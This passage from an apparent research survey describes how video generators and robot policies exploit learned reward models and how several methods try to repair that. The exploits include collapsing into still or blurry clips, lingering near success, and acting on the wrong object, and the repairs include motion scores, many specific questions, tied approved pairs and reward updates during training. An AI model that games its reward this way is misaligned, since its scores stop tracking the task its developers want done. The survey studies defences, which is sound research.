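The LongCat team's separate motion reward counteracted the tendency towards still videos, but adding a term does not always fix the original reward. In a weighted sum, a clip can make up for lost motion with a higher score on another term. Li and colleagues added a motion score to their original reward model for video editing, measuring how well the edit's motion matched the source video. This reduced the share of cases in which a clip with less motion scored highest from 51% to 31%. Giving the model frame differences and retraining it reduced the share to zero.

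*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) replaces one overall judgment with many specific ones. A language model divides a prompt into objects, actions and relations, then writes yes-or-no questions about them. It also adds questions about physics and visual quality, which a frozen VLM answers by comparing the generated clip with a real video of the same scene. Training adjusts the generator to make the VLM more likely to give the desired answers and prewritten explanations.

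The training set had 5,077 videos and 24,252 questions, or about five per video. The generator's VBench-2.0 score rose from 52.99 to 55.38, compared with 53.55 for the best rival reward. Specific questions make it harder to earn full reward with one convincing detail. But the same VLM answers all of them, so if it does not use frame order, adding questions about order will not help.

Another problem is that a reward model may score a few videos far above others that are just as good. The usual preference loss rewards a large gap between good and bad videos but does not limit differences among the good ones. A generator can then learn to imitate whatever feature earns the highest scores. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, add pairs in which people approved both videos. The loss for such a pair is

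L = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

where *d* is the difference between the two scores and σ converts a score difference into a probability. The loss is lowest when *d* is zero, so training pulls the scores of approved videos together.

The complete reward model was 80.1% accurate at judging physics and deformed subjects in videos from unfamiliar generators, but only 60.3% accurate at judging whether videos matched their prompts. Lian and colleagues also report better results when training a generator with it. Their method makes extreme scores less likely, but a bad video that the model mistakes for an approved one can still score as well as a good one.

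### Updating the reward model during training

In *CORE*, Su and colleagues update the reward model ten times on the generator's latest clips before each generator update, to counter distribution shift.

If the reward model only learned to tell real clips from generated ones, it could rely on irrelevant digital artefacts. Su and colleagues therefore also train it to prefer good real videos to poor ones, such as real videos with little motion. Part of the generator's loss is

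max(0, score of real video − score of generated video)

This term stops rewarding the generator once its clip scores as high as a real video for the same prompt, so it does not push the generator toward extreme scores. Two other terms keep the generator and its internal features close to real videos.

These additional terms matter because updating the reward model alone did not stop two simpler versions of the method from losing motion. With the full method, the share of moving clips rose from 68.1% to 86.7% after 600 steps. The average of six quality measures rose from 81.4 to 84.1, but all of the gain came from increased motion, and the other five measures fell slightly on balance. One of the simpler versions looked fine at step 400 but had collapsed by step 750, so a longer run would be a stronger test of the full method.

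Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, also update their reward models during training, but these models judge motion directly. One starts from the change in a pixel's brightness that the estimated motion does not explain:

δ = ∂I/∂t + u · ∂I/∂h + v · ∂I/∂w

Here *I* is brightness, *h* and *w* are the pixel's coordinates, and *u* and *v* are its estimated speeds in those directions. Smooth, consistent motion should make δ small. But when the researchers trained the generator to minimize δ, it produced blurry, static videos, because δ is also small when nothing changes. They instead trained a classifier to recognize the patterns of δ found in real videos.

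Their other reward model tracks points through the whole clip, choosing new ones at random each time so that it is harder for the generator to exploit any particular set. The generator also continues to train on real videos. Ye and colleagues report that this combination counteracts the loss of motion that often follows ordinary fine-tuning.

These methods don't transfer directly to robots, because a recording of a robot failing is also a real video. Updating a robot's reward model requires someone or something to label new attempts as successes or failures, and those labels can also be wrong.

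### Comparing the repairs

The table compares the repairs by the exploits they target and the tests they have had during policy training.

| Repair | Targeted exploit | Exploit that can remain | Test during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewound or reversed videos | Reward for elapsed time | Holding a pose that looks close to success | Mixed results for ReWiND with a true reward |
| Simulated failures | Near misses that look successful | Confusing views and rare events | SOLE-R1 as the only reward on 40 tasks |
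| Shuffled and held pairs | Scrambled or stuttering clips | Smooth motion in the wrong direction | One generator, judged on overall quality |
| Frame differences with fake-motion clips | Frozen or slowed clips | Natural motion towards the wrong result | Two generators |
| DiTaR | Irrelevant visual changes and lingering | Exploits that a true reward would discourage | 16 simulated tasks, always with a true reward |
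| Re-rendered images | Acting on the wrong object | Wrong order and hidden side effects | Two simulated tasks, then a real robot |
| Extra cameras | Staged views | Errors that the model ignores in every view | None, only recorded videos |
| Stricter threshold | Doubtful successes | Failures the model is confident about | A real robot, combined with other changes |
| Several rewards or questions | Satisfying a single criterion | Errors that the judgments share | Video generators |
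| Similar scores for approved videos | Imitating a few extreme examples | Bad videos mistaken for good ones | One generator |
| Updated reward models | Drifting away from the training data | Errors in the new labels | Video generators |

The clearest evidence that a method removed a specific exploit is for re-rendering, because Luo and colleagues measured wrong-object failures separately and compared the result with training on the true outcome. There is similar evidence that the motion-aware reward removed motion collapse, though from fewer clips.

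No repair has had an equivalent test for the order of events. Training on shuffled pairs addresses order most directly, but the generator's results do not show whether it made fewer ordering mistakes. A suitable robot experiment would train one policy with the repaired reward and another with the original, both on a task like the blender example, then use sensors to count how often each policy does the steps in the wrong order.
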